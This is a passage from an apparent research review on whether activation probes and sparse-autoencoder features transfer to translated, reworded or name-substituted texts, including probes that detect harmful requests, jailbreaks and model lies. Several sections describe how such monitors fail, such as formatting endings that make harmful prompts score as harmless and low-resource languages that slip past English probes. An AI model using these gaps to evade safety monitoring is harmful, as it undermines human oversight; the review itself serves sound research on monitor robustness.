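| 7 | 40168 | Technical terms from computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 51330 | Laboratory equipment, fluids and particles | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Latent 40168 behaves like a typical surface cue. Its description has nothing to do with living rooms, yet it is the second-best latent in English and no better than guessing in French. Latent 51330 is harder to explain. Its description looks just as irrelevant, and o1 ranked it last, but it has the highest AUC in French. The researchers suggest that the description may be wrong or that the French test set may contain its own surface cue, but did not investigate further.

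The researchers say that o1 ordered the latents roughly by their scores on the French texts. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.75 for the first seven latents but falls to 0.17 when the eighth is included.

Going from eight latents to one raised the AUC by 0.024 on "living room" and by 0.052 on QNLI. The first gain is small enough that it could be sampling error. Latent 122774 alone scores 0.640 on the French texts, so the eight-latent probe must have scored about 0.616. That probe's English score would have been close to 1.0, so pruning recovered only about 6% of the AUC lost in translation.

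The February 2025 version of the paper appears to misstate the result for the politician task. It reports that the AUC "increases" by 0.077 after pruning, then concludes that the task needs all eight latents, but an increase would point to the opposite conclusion. The appendix lists this task as the one on which pruning failed, and according to the caption of the accompanying plot, two tasks improve and one does not. The AUC almost certainly decreased by 0.077. A decrease also fits the difficulty of the task, since a probe that has to combine several weak signals will perform worse when it loses seven of them.

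Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that spurious latents are not the main reason for the poor transfer, and they favour the second explanation. This seems right for "living room", where pruning helped little and the best latent clearly failed on French. The support is mostly indirect for the other two tasks, because the researchers don't report examining individual latents in the same way.

Pruning can remove a latent whose description looks irrelevant, but it can't correct a relevant latent that responds to too narrow a range of texts. Even when told how the test texts had changed, o1 ranked the English-bound latent first, and nothing in the latent's description suggested a lower rank. The two explanations are also less distinct than they seem, because if the concept is a living room in any language, the English phrase is itself a surface cue, and latent 122774 mostly detects that phrase.

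### Is English training data to blame?

In an earlier post, the researchers reached a milder conclusion about the variants. They found that the two kinds of probe were within the margin of error of each other on most tasks, but that the dense probe did clearly better on the translated ones. They attributed this gap to Google having trained the Gemma SAEs mainly on English text. They gave the example of a latent that detects "control group" in English with an AUC of 1 but does not fire on the Spanish, German or French translations.

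The post and the later paper used different SAE probes. The post's probe chose 100 latents from an SAE with a million latents, of which about 193 fire on an average token. The paper's SAE was smaller and sparser, which alone could explain some of the change on the tasks without translation. The researchers also came to view SAE probes less favourably overall. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) describes their results as "substantially more negative" than before and reports that apparent advantages for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had built a strong enough alternative.

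The explanation from training data is plausible because an SAE has a limited number of latents, and a latent for living rooms in French reduces the reconstruction error only if French texts about living rooms appear during training. But the public record for this latent doesn't confirm what the SAE was trained on. Neuronpedia lists the Pile, a mostly English collection, as the source of the text it displays for the latent, but the SAE may have been trained on other text. A direct test would train two SAEs on the same layer, one on English text and one on multilingual text, and compare them on the same variants.

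Smith and colleagues ran a similar experiment, using chat data instead of other languages. Their probes detect harmful intent in prompts that contain jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. For the shifted test set, they used jailbreaks that were not in the probes' training data. This is close to a reworded variant, since a new jailbreak changes the wording around a request but not the intent behind it.

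The dense probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit even the training set. With about 20 latents, an SAE probe fitted the training set and did well on new texts of the same kind, but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the dense probes. Training data appears to matter a good deal, but something else must account for the other half of the gap.

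A probe with one latent failed on harmful intent, which seems to be spread over many latents, each of which may respond to the wording of particular jailbreaks. Living rooms, by contrast, have a latent of their own, at least in English. One latent was not enough for the politician task either.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found a more mixed pattern for answerability, meaning whether a model recognises that it can answer a question. The paper also used SAEs for Gemma 2 and included some test sets built for the study. Dense probes did better than SAE features on texts from the training domain, but transfer to other domains varied sharply. Features chosen on SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, transferred well to the Equation, IDK and Celebrity test sets but performed almost at chance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

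The same features can thus look robust or useless depending on which test set a researcher picks. Kantamneni and colleagues had only one variant per task, so they could not see this variation. A German or Chinese version of the living-room texts might give quite a different number from the French one. Answerability is more complicated because a question can be unanswerable for different reasons. A passage may not contain the answer, or an equation may lack a value needed to solve it. A feature that detects the first need not fire on the second, so poor transfer there could result from how broadly the researchers define the concept.

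### Is the encoder to blame?

Barin-Pacela, Joshi, Camacho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that the SAE's encoder, which computes the latents, causes the recent failures on shifted data. In their view, the decoder's directions can be good enough even where the latents are wrong.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose that two coordinates of an activation matter. The coordinate r is 1 if the text mentions a living room and 0 otherwise, and the coordinate l is 1 for English and −1 for French. Here are two possible encoders for a living-room latent:

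A: h = max(0, r)

B: h = max(0, r + l − 1)

| Text | r | l | Latent with A | Latent with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, living room | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English, other topic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French, living room | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| French, other topic | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The two encoders give the same output on every English text, so training on English text alone does not favor A over B. B gives every French text a zero, so the latent's AUC falls to 0.5.

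A dense probe is much safer in this example because it adds up weighted coordinates without a cut-off. If it puts some weight on the language coordinate, the scores of all French texts shift by the same amount, so their order stays the same and the AUC is still 1.0. The SAE encoder loses information under the same shift because it sets everything below its cut-off to zero. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, which keeps a value z if it exceeds a threshold θ learned for that latent and otherwise replaces it with zero. A shift common to all French texts could therefore set a latent to zero for all of them. Real activations are far messier, but the example gives one reason why translation might hurt SAE probes more than dense probes.

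The alternative that Barin-Pacela and colleagues favour is classical sparse coding. It does away with the fixed encoder formula and searches, separately for each activation x, for the non-negative latents h that minimise

‖x − (Dh + d)‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where D and d belong to the decoder. This is the SAE's own training objective, but it is now solved afresh for every example. In the technical term, an SAE's encoder amortises this search: it learns one quick formula during training and applies it to every later input. The formula can be accurate for the kinds of input it trained on and poor for others.

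Suppose that encoder B's decoder has the directions (1, 0) for living rooms, (0, 1) for English and (0, −1) for French, and that d is zero. A French text about a living room has the activation (1, −1). With λ = 0.2, the minimum is at 0.9 for the living-room latent, 0.9 for the French latent and zero for the English one. (For the living-room latent, the quantity to minimise is (1 − h)² + 0.2h, which is smallest at h = 0.9.) Using the same decoder, the search recovers the living-room latent that encoder B missed.

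Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that sparse coding keeps the difference in accuracy between familiar and shifted data near zero. They also tested hybrids between sparse coding and a fixed encoder, and performance on shifted data recovered as the methods relied less on the encoder. Searching for the latents at test time helped substantially even with a decoder taken from an SAE, which suggests that neither the decoder's directions nor sparsity itself is at fault. They study compositional generalisation, in which familiar factors appear in new combinations, and a living room in a French text is arguably one such combination. Their criticism also applies to linear probes, as their title suggests.

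There is weak evidence that this could apply to the living-room latent, number 122774. Neuronpedia lists the output tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes most if one skips the model's remaining layers. For this latent, the first is "Wohnzimmer", German for "living room", with a score of 0.74. The top ten also include the Chinese equivalent, 客厅, as well as "lounge", "sofa" and "couch". The decoder direction therefore seems less tied to English than the encoder's response is.

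This is only weak evidence, because "living room" is two words in English and can't appear as a single token, which leaves places near the top open to languages that use one word, and because skipping the later layers is a crude approximation. A proper test would keep this SAE's decoder, search for the latents on the French texts, and check whether latent 122774 now separates them. If it does, the problem was in the encoder. If it doesn't, the French activations probably lack this direction, and the SAE would need other latents for French.

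### Where SAE probes may still help

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reports that SAE probes generalised better from synthetic to real messages than standard probes or attention probes (which learn how much weight to give each token). It was working with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, on detecting personal information in messages to an AI agent. To protect users' privacy, the probes had to be trained on synthetic messages but work on real ones.

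This is a company's account of its own product work on one task. But the shift is realistic, and the result suggests that which kind of probe does better depends on the task. A possible reason comes from the earlier post by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which SAE probes tended to do better relative to dense ones when a single latent could do the task alone. Names and phone numbers may well have such latents, whereas harmful intent apparently does not. The living-room latent shows that having such a latent isn't enough, because it also has to fire on the new texts.

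Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, try to reconcile the positive and negative findings by separating two uses of SAEs. They accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, but argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering concepts nobody was looking for. Detecting living rooms in French is an example of the first use, and discovering that a dataset's labels follow its punctuation is an example of the second.

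The same distinction matters when a researcher chooses which variants to build. Running a dense probe over general text can reveal the cue it relies on, as it did with the full stops in the ChatGPT dataset. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* points out that this check might miss a cue that is only the second or third most relevant latent, because the strongest one would dominate the list. An SAE probe lists its latents separately, so the researcher could still find a weaker cue and build a variant that removes it.

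## Translated variants

Translation changes nearly every word of a text but should preserve its meaning. A probe that still works on translated texts can't be relying on particular English words, so translation is a fairly demanding test. Published results are mixed. The living-room latent mostly failed in French, but a team at Anthropic found that a classifier built on latents handled translation better than one built on raw activations. Among dense probes, one trained on English lies scored perfectly in four other languages, while one trained on harmful English requests did little better than chance in Amharic.

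### How researchers translate a test set

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) built *XNLI*, a widely used translated benchmark for natural language inference. They first collected 7,500 new English sentence pairs. They took 250 sentences from each of ten sources and asked crowdworkers to pair each one with three new sentences: one that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. Four other workers then relabelled each pair, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 93% of the pairs.

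Professional translators put the pairs into 14 other languages, including Swahili and Urdu, and the researchers reused the English labels for the translations. The translators handled the two sentences in each pair separately so that no context from the first would be added to the second.

A copied label stays correct only if translation preserves the relation between the two sentences. Two bilingual annotators labelled samples in English and French, and recovered the original label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones. With only 100 examples per annotator in each language, the true difference could be several points larger, or zero. The researchers also found a Chinese pair whose original label was wrong after translation, because "upright" had become "sitting upright", which contradicts "standing". They had to search for such a case, which suggests that there are few.

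Translation also preserves surface cues, which is the more serious limitation for testing probes. Conneau and colleagues found that a translation of "no", "not" or "never" was among the two strongest clues to contradiction in every language. A probe that detects negation could therefore do well in all 15 languages without judging whether the two sentences contradict each other. The first sentence is also about twice as long as the second in every language.

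Machine translation is cheaper and now more common. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) used a small version of NLLB-200, an open translation model, to translate 450 prompts into nine languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) used Google Translate for four African languages and had native speakers correct the output. They then wrote a second version of each prompt that kept the harmful intent but fitted the local culture. Kantamneni and colleagues translated with GPT-4o, a general language model.

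### What changes inside the model

Translating a text changes its sequence of tokens and often makes it much longer. Balani and Panda counted the tokens that Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, uses per word of the English original. The average is 1.07 for Mandarin and 8.19 for Telugu, so the model has to combine many small fragments to form a typical Telugu word before it can use the word's meaning.

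Translation also changes word order, which can make a probe that reads only the last token less accurate, as may have happened in the living-room test. Balani and Panda first wrap each prompt in the model's chat format, so the last token is presumably part of the format and the same in every language, which removes one source of difference.

A classifier trained on English can work in another language only if a text and its translation produce similar vectors. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues trained for this directly by keeping an English sentence encoder fixed and training an encoder for each other language to place a translation close to the English original. *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (2018) trained a classifier on fixed sentence vectors, tuned its settings on English alone, and applied it unchanged to every language in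 XNLI. This is a transfer test in the sense used here. Unlike these encoders, general language models mostly learn to predict text, without an explicit objective that pulls translations together, so researchers have to test whether their activations line up across languages.

### A translated test that favoured latents

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained their classifiers on harmful and harmless synthetic prompts about biology. They put one of their synthetic test sets into several languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. On this set, the classifier on latents reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one on raw activations. The gap was smaller on the same prompts before translation. The researchers take this as evidence that classifiers built on latents may generalise better to other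 languages and formats, although they describe all of this work as preliminary.

In an experiment they ran on Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better than latents on a test set labelled "human", so the advantage of latents did not extend to every kind of new text.

Translation also seems to have left a surface cue in place. The researchers' classifier gave a large weight to a latent that fires on instructions about academic formatting, such as "use 2000 words and italics for headers". In the training data these instructions occurred mostly in harmless prompts, so the classifier treated them as a sign of harmlessness. The latent also fires on 10–15% of the prompts in the translated set, most of them harmless. When the researchers removed the latent and retrained the classifier, its performance fell on most test sets, apparently including the translated one.

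The classifier on raw activations relied on the same cue. When the researchers added each of three endings about academic formatting to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. The cue therefore probably accounts for some of both classifiers' AUC on the translated set. Part of the latents' lead could even come from the formatting latent working well in Korean, which would show transfer of the formatting cue, not of information about harm.

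### Why the two tests may disagree

The most obvious difference between the living-room test and the Anthropic test is what the labels depend on. A single short phrase decides the living-room label, and one latent accounted for almost all of the English score. A request about biological weapons can be recognized from many parts of its text. Bricken and colleagues also trained a small decision tree, whose latents respond to dangerous pathogens, to turning something into an aerosol, and to keeping a pathogen viable. If one of these latents fails to respond to its concept in Korean, the others may still detect the request.

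Reading more tokens has a similar effect. Bricken and colleagues tried taking each latent's value at the last token and, alternatively, taking the highest value it reached anywhere in the prompt, which is called max-pooling. A small calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose that a latent recognises a foreign mention of its concept only 28% of the time, roughly the rate implied by an AUC of 0.64. If a text mentions the concept five times and the latent's responses are independent, it fires at least once with probability

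1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 0.81

With no false alarms, the AUC rises from 0.64 to ½ + 0.81/2, or about 0.90. But max-pooling also collects false alarms. If the latent fires by mistake on one token in a thousand, about 10% of harmless 100-token texts will contain a false alarm, and the AUC drops to about 0.86.

Bricken and colleagues do not state which method produced the scores of 0.96 and 0.90. Max-pooling seems likely, because they report that it allowed latents to beat raw activations on every synthetic set.

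Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to raw activations. A latent is supposed to stand for something on its own, so a high value anywhere in the text is a meaningful sign. A single number in a raw activation usually isn't, and taking its maximum over the text may produce little of use. They therefore built a stronger baseline with attention pooling. If x₁, x₂, … are the activations of the text's tokens, the probe computes

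score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

The probe learns both q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which determines what the probe measures at each token. It can therefore put most of its weight on the few tokens that matter.

They tested this on 60 randomly chosen datasets, with SAE probes that used 128 latents. Max-pooling raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% of datasets to 19.6%, as long as the baselines could use only the last token. Once the baselines could use attention pooling as well, the figure fell to 8.7%. (These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, not 60, so some datasets may have dropped out of the comparison. In any case, a handful of datasets decides the result.)

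This makes the Anthropic result less convincing but doesn't overturn it. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the check on ordinary test texts, so it doesn't show how attention pooling would perform on translated texts. Bricken and colleagues also found that max-pooling substantially improved the raw-activation classifier on their synthetic sets, so their baseline was less disadvantaged than the criticism suggests.

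Kantamneni and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that the Anthropic dataset happens to be one of the few on which SAE probes win. They could not check this because they had no access to the data.

The SAEs also differ. The one that produced the 0.96 result was apparently trained on a mix of 90% biology text, and Bricken and colleagues found that extra biology text improved the latent-based classifier on every test set except the "human" one. Extra biology text should produce finer latents for biology, but it is less clear why it would make them work in Korean. The difference between a broad topic and an exact phrase seems to best explain the disagreement, and pooling probably contributed.

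### Latents that several languages share

An SAE trained mainly on English can still learn latents that work in other languages, although the living-room latent might suggest otherwise. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B, a model trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. Both SAEs were trained on 250 million tokens of the mostly English Pile, yet many of their latents respond to the same grammatical concept in many languages.

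To measure this, the researchers trained a dense probe for each combination of a language and a grammatical concept, such as plural number in French or past tense in German. For each probe, they estimated how much its output would change if each latent changed, and kept the 32 latents with the largest effect. They then divided the number of latents shared by the lists for different languages by the number that appeared in any of them. This overlap reached 50% for some concepts, which for two lists of 32 means about 21 shared latents. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

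Brinkmann and colleagues used an ablation, which removes some latents and measures the drop in performance, to test whether the probes depend on the shared ones. When they removed every latent that was influential in at least two languages, the probes' average performance on Llama-3-8B fell to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it to 64%. Most of what the probes detect therefore depends on a fairly small group of latents that work across many languages.

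Some of these latents are not specific to one concept, however. Lists for different concepts had an average of 13.9% of their shared latents in common, and those for masculine gender and singular number had 40.6%. The researchers attribute this overlap to the many words that express both at once, such as the French "il".

These findings weaken the idea that English training data alone explains the living-room latent, but they don't rule out that explanation for rare concepts. Even a small amount of French text contains thousands of plural nouns, but it may hardly mention living rooms.

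*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) also reports that many latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, respond to the same concept across languages. The SAEs had up to 34 million latents and were trained only on text, but some latents also responded to images of a concept.

The checks behind such claims mostly measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues had language models judge this for texts on which a latent fired. They found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present. The living-room latent has high specificity but low sensitivity, at least in French. A collection of the texts on which it fires most strongly would not reveal this failure, because it would not include the French texts the latent misses. Translating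 texts known to contain the concept is one of the simpler ways to find such gaps.

### Toxic messages in five languages

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* reports both a transfer score and something close to a refit score. Gallifant and colleagues trained classifiers to detect toxic messages from the activations of Gemma 2 models, using a dataset with texts in five languages. For each text, they summed each latent's values over all tokens and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. They then trained a logistic regression on all of these binary values.

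Training and testing in the same language gave the best results throughout, with F1 scores above 0.99 for English in some settings. F1 combines the share of toxic texts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged texts that are toxic. A classifier trained on English scored 15–20% lower on Spanish, Russian and German than one trained on the language itself.

The transfer and refit scores suggest that the latents carry the information in each language, but an English classifier can use only part of it. This is consistent with some latents being shared across languages and others being tied to one language. The loss could also come from differences in the messages themselves. If people wrote them in their own languages, rather than the messages being strict translations, then insults, topics and ideas of what counts as toxic would vary with the language. Conneau and colleagues cite earlier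 work on sentiment in which such cultural differences, not the language, caused most of the errors.

Gallifant and colleagues also translated the foreign texts into English before classifying them, but this did not beat applying the English classifier directly to the originals. In 2018, by contrast, Conneau and colleagues got their best results on XNLI by translating the test texts into English. The more recent model apparently does enough of the translation internally that a separate step adds little, at least for languages with plenty of text online.

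The paper concludes that latents did better than raw activations. But the latents came from every token and the baseline used only the last one, which is the comparison Kantamneni and colleagues had found misleading. In the paper's own summary, the full set of latents reached the highest scores, but raw activations varied less from one setting to another, and small selections of latents had a better average.

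### Lies about capital cities

The best score on a translated test comes from *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), which studies whether a language model's activations reveal that it is lying. Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, about capital cities in five languages and collected its activations for honest answers and for lies. A probe trained only on the English examples separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.000.

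The probe did not read the activations directly. Nyoma first ran 48 neutral English prompts through the model and used the resulting activations as fixed reference points. Each activation x then became a list of 48 numbers

(cos(x, r₁), cos(x, r₂), …, cos(x, r₄₈))

where cos is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and r₁ to r₄₈ are the reference activations. Nyoma designed this to compare models whose activations have different lengths, and used the same reference points for all five languages.

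A perfect score on a translated set does not establish that the model represents lying in the same way in every language, because the probe may be detecting how the lies were prompted. In the main experiments, Nyoma got the model to lie with instructions for a role-playing game, while honest answers followed a plain question. If the capital-city prompts used the same method, every lie came with instructions to pretend and no honest answer did. Translation would preserve that difference, so a probe that detects a request to role-play would score just as well in Russian as one that detects lying.

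This design made lie prompts longer than honest ones, averaging 72.9 tokens against 42.8, so Nyoma added neutral filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. The AUC stayed at 1.000 in every language. This rules out length, but it introduces a new cue, because every honest prompt now contains filler and no lie prompt does. Filler can matter, since the same change lowered one AUC from 0.96 to almost zero in Nyoma's test of transfer between models.

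Nyoma also got models to lie by asking them to bluff in a game, without telling them what false answer to give. Probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other had an average AUC of 0.873 when the models belonged to the same family. Changing the instructions therefore lowered the score more than changing the language did, which suggests that part of the perfect score came from the role-play format. The 0.873 is still well above chance, so the probes probably detect something common to both kinds of lie. A test that changes the language and the instructions together is still missing.

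### Harmful requests and easy negatives

Language models refuse harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages, which have little text online. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) investigated whether the models fail to represent such requests as harmful, or represent them as harmful and answer anyway. They averaged activations separately for harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages and used the difference between the two averages as a harmfulness direction. A prompt's score is how far its activation lies along that direction.

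Across three models and 23 languages, most of the direction's AUCs were above 0.85, and even the lowest were far above chance. Prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, but harmful ones still tended to score higher than harmless ones. A fixed threshold would therefore miss many harmful requests in those languages, even when the direction ranks prompts well enough to give a high AUC.

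Balani and Panda argue that these AUCs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the harmless prompts were too easy to distinguish from the harmful ones. Their own experiment compares two conditions. In the easy condition, the harmful prompts come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The two sets differ in topic, phrasing and length as well as in harmfulness. In the hard condition, both kinds come from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs dangerous requests with similarly worded safe ones, such as a question about how to kill a person and one about how to kill a frozen computer program. These safe prompts are hard negatives, meaning negative examples that share the wording or topic of the positives.

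Each condition has 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Balani and Panda trained a logistic regression probe on last-token activations from the English prompts, chose the layer that worked best in English, and applied the probe unchanged to nine translations. They did this for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. These are the AUCs, with the three low-resource languages at the bottom.

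| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
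| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With easy negatives, the probe on Qwen seems to work almost perfectly in every language. With hard negatives, it still works well in the high-resource languages, but its score drops by about 0.2 in Telugu and Swahili and is close to chance in Amharic. The 95% confidence interval for Amharic is 0.496 to 0.601, which includes the chance level of 0.5.

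The Gaussian model from the earlier worked example shows how easy negatives can hide such a loss. Suppose harmful and harmless English prompts differ by 4 standard deviations on a coordinate for harmfulness. In the easy condition, they also differ by 4 on a coordinate for topic and style. Now suppose translation into a low-resource language shrinks the harmfulness difference to 1 but leaves the topic and style difference at 4.

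The easy probe weights the two coordinates equally. In English, the class means are √(4² + 4²), or about 5.66, standard deviations apart, and the AUC is 1.000. After translation, the distance is (4 · 1 + 4 · 4)/√32, or about 3.54, and the AUC is 0.994. The hard probe uses only the harmfulness coordinate, because topic doesn't separate the classes. Its AUC falls from 0.998 to 0.760. Translation removes three quarters of the harmfulness difference in both cases, but with easy negatives the AUC falls by only 0.006. The Swahili figures look similar.

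Part of the effect comes from AUC's upper limit of 1. When two differences each separate the classes almost perfectly, a probe can lose most of one and still score nearly the same. Balani and Panda also directly measured one surface cue, prompt length, which alone reaches an AUC of 0.688 in the easy condition and 0.534 in the hard one.

The comparison between the two conditions is imperfect because the harmful prompts change along with the harmless ones. The paper's description of XSTest is also confused, at one point calling the 200 harmful prompts safe when they are presumably the dangerous half of the benchmark. Even so, the English scores are nearly perfect in both conditions, so XSTest isn't too difficult for a linear probe.

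### Is the translation to blame?

A poor translation could produce the same pattern. The difference between a dangerous request and its safe counterpart may depend on a single word, and mistranslating that word removes the difference. Balani and Panda therefore translated the prompts back into English with the same model and compared them with the originals using chrF, a score based on shared short character sequences. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all score about 68, yet the AUC on Qwen falls by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Across the nine languages, the correlation between resource level and the loss of AUC is still about 0.70 on both models after controlling for chrF.

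This makes it less likely that translation quality is the whole explanation. But the control is fairly weak, because chrF averages over the whole text, and a prompt can score well even if the one word that decides its label is wrong. Native speakers could settle the question by labelling the translated prompts, as bilingual annotators did for XNLI.

The number of tokens per word also predicts the loss. Once Balani and Panda control for both this and chrF, the correlation with resource level falls to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya, and neither is statistically significant. Splitting words into many fragments may therefore contribute to the loss. Hindi is an exception, with about as many tokens per word as Amharic on Qwen but a loss of only 0.069. Nine languages are too few to separate these explanations.

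Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades in low-resource languages. Their results don't quite establish this, because all their scores outside English come from probes trained on English. Testing a probe trained on Amharic would help, although 450 prompts are not many for training one. Whatever the cause of the low scores, an English probe is unreliable as a monitor in these languages.

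The disagreement with Aziz and colleagues is also smaller than it looks from their title. They claim only that a complete absence of information about harmfulness can't explain many of the failures, which is compatible with a weakened representation. They also show that a few examples in the target language help to set a better threshold, but a new threshold would not change the AUCs that Balani and Panda report.

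### Measuring the direction instead of the score

Oppong and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion with a different measure. They compute the difference r between the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts, once for English and once for each of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They then calculate how much of the English difference survives in the other language:

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

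A share of 100% would mean that the translated harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart along the English direction as the English prompts are. At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and often slightly negative. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at about 27%.

A small retained share does not always mean a low AUC, because AUC depends on how far apart the classes are relative to the spread within each class. If the English classes are 10 standard deviations apart, a language that retains 10% still has a distance of 1 standard deviation and an AUC of 0.76. A negative share is harder to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who found AUCs well above chance for Swahili and Amharic on Qwen. They derived their direction from ten languages instead of English alone and used different prompts, and either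 difference could contribute to the discrepancy.

Oppong and colleagues computed the retained share for both literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the prompts, a comparison that most translated sets don't allow. The two shares differed by at most about 3 percentage points. The literal translations alone lost nearly all of the English difference, so most of the loss on this measure comes from the change of language rather than the change of cultural setting.

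## Variants with substituted names

Researchers substitute names in two kinds of test. In a sentiment task, the name is incidental, so changing it should affect neither the label nor the score. In a task about the person named, such as whether they are American, the label depends on a fact about that person, so after a swap the language model has to recall a different fact before a probe can detect it.

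| Task | Original | After the substitution | Correct label before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence negative? | I hate Katy Perry. | I hate Taylor Swift. | Yes, yes |
| Is this person American? | Carl Sagan | Dante Alighieri | Yes, no |
| Is this person male? | Dante Alighieri | Donald Duck | Yes, yes |

In the sentiment task, a large change in score after a name is substituted is a fault, even if the sentences are unlabelled. In the tasks about people, a change may be correct, so it is more useful to test whether one direction in the activations encodes the attribute for different groups, such as medieval poets and cartoon characters.

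### Names that should not matter

Most studies of incidental names predate 2022 and test trained classifiers by their outputs. They use either templates or swaps. A template is a sentence with a gap for the name, which allows full control but makes the text rather artificial. A swap replaces one reference to a person in real human-written text.

In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) built the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which has 8,640 sentences, such as "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking", made from eleven templates. Each template has a slot for a person, which they filled with 40 first names, half common among African Americans and half among European Americans, and with 20 phrases such as "my mom" and "my dad". Fifty teams in a competition on emotion in tweets ran their systems on these sentences without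 knowing what they were for, producing 219 sets of scores.

The comparison by race uses only first names, so it is the cleaner test of names. Of the 36 systems that rated how positive a sentence is, 29 gave consistently higher scores to sentences with European American names. Of the 46 that rated anger, 28 gave higher scores to sentences with African American names. The differences were small, typically around 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

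A simple baseline that used only the words in the training tweets was far less sensitive to race. Its differences varied by less than 0.002, while those of some submitted systems varied by up to 0.15. This suggests that much of the submitted systems' sensitivity came from outside resources, such as word vectors trained on large text collections. Another possible explanation is that most of the names never appeared in the training tweets.

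A system can pass this test and still be sensitive to who is in the sentence. In the comparison by gender, 12 systems showed no significant overall difference on anger because differences in opposite directions cancelled out. Their scores for matching sentences differed by about 0.04 in each direction, roughly twice as much as in the systems that consistently favoured women. The lack of an overall difference is reassuring for someone worried about bias against a group, but a probe that behaved this way would still be responding to something irrelevant.

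Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, took 1,000 comments containing "he", "she" or a similar pronoun from each of four online sources and replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures. Starting from pronouns avoids selecting comments that already suit a particular kind of name. They tested one model that scores toxicity from 0 to 1 and another that scores sentiment from −1 to 1.

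In Prabhakaran and colleagues' introductory example, "I hate Justin Timberlake" gets a toxicity score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" gets 0.69. In the real comments, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring name for the same comment averaged 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment. They conclude that the sentiment model is much more sensitive to names. Some of the difference is due to the sentiment scale being twice as wide, and after adjusting for this, the sentiment model is less than twice as sensitive as the toxicity model.

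They also measured how often a name changes the verdict. For a given threshold, they compared the comments flagged as toxic with the original pronoun and with a name:

distance = 1 − (comments flagged both times) / (comments flagged at least once)

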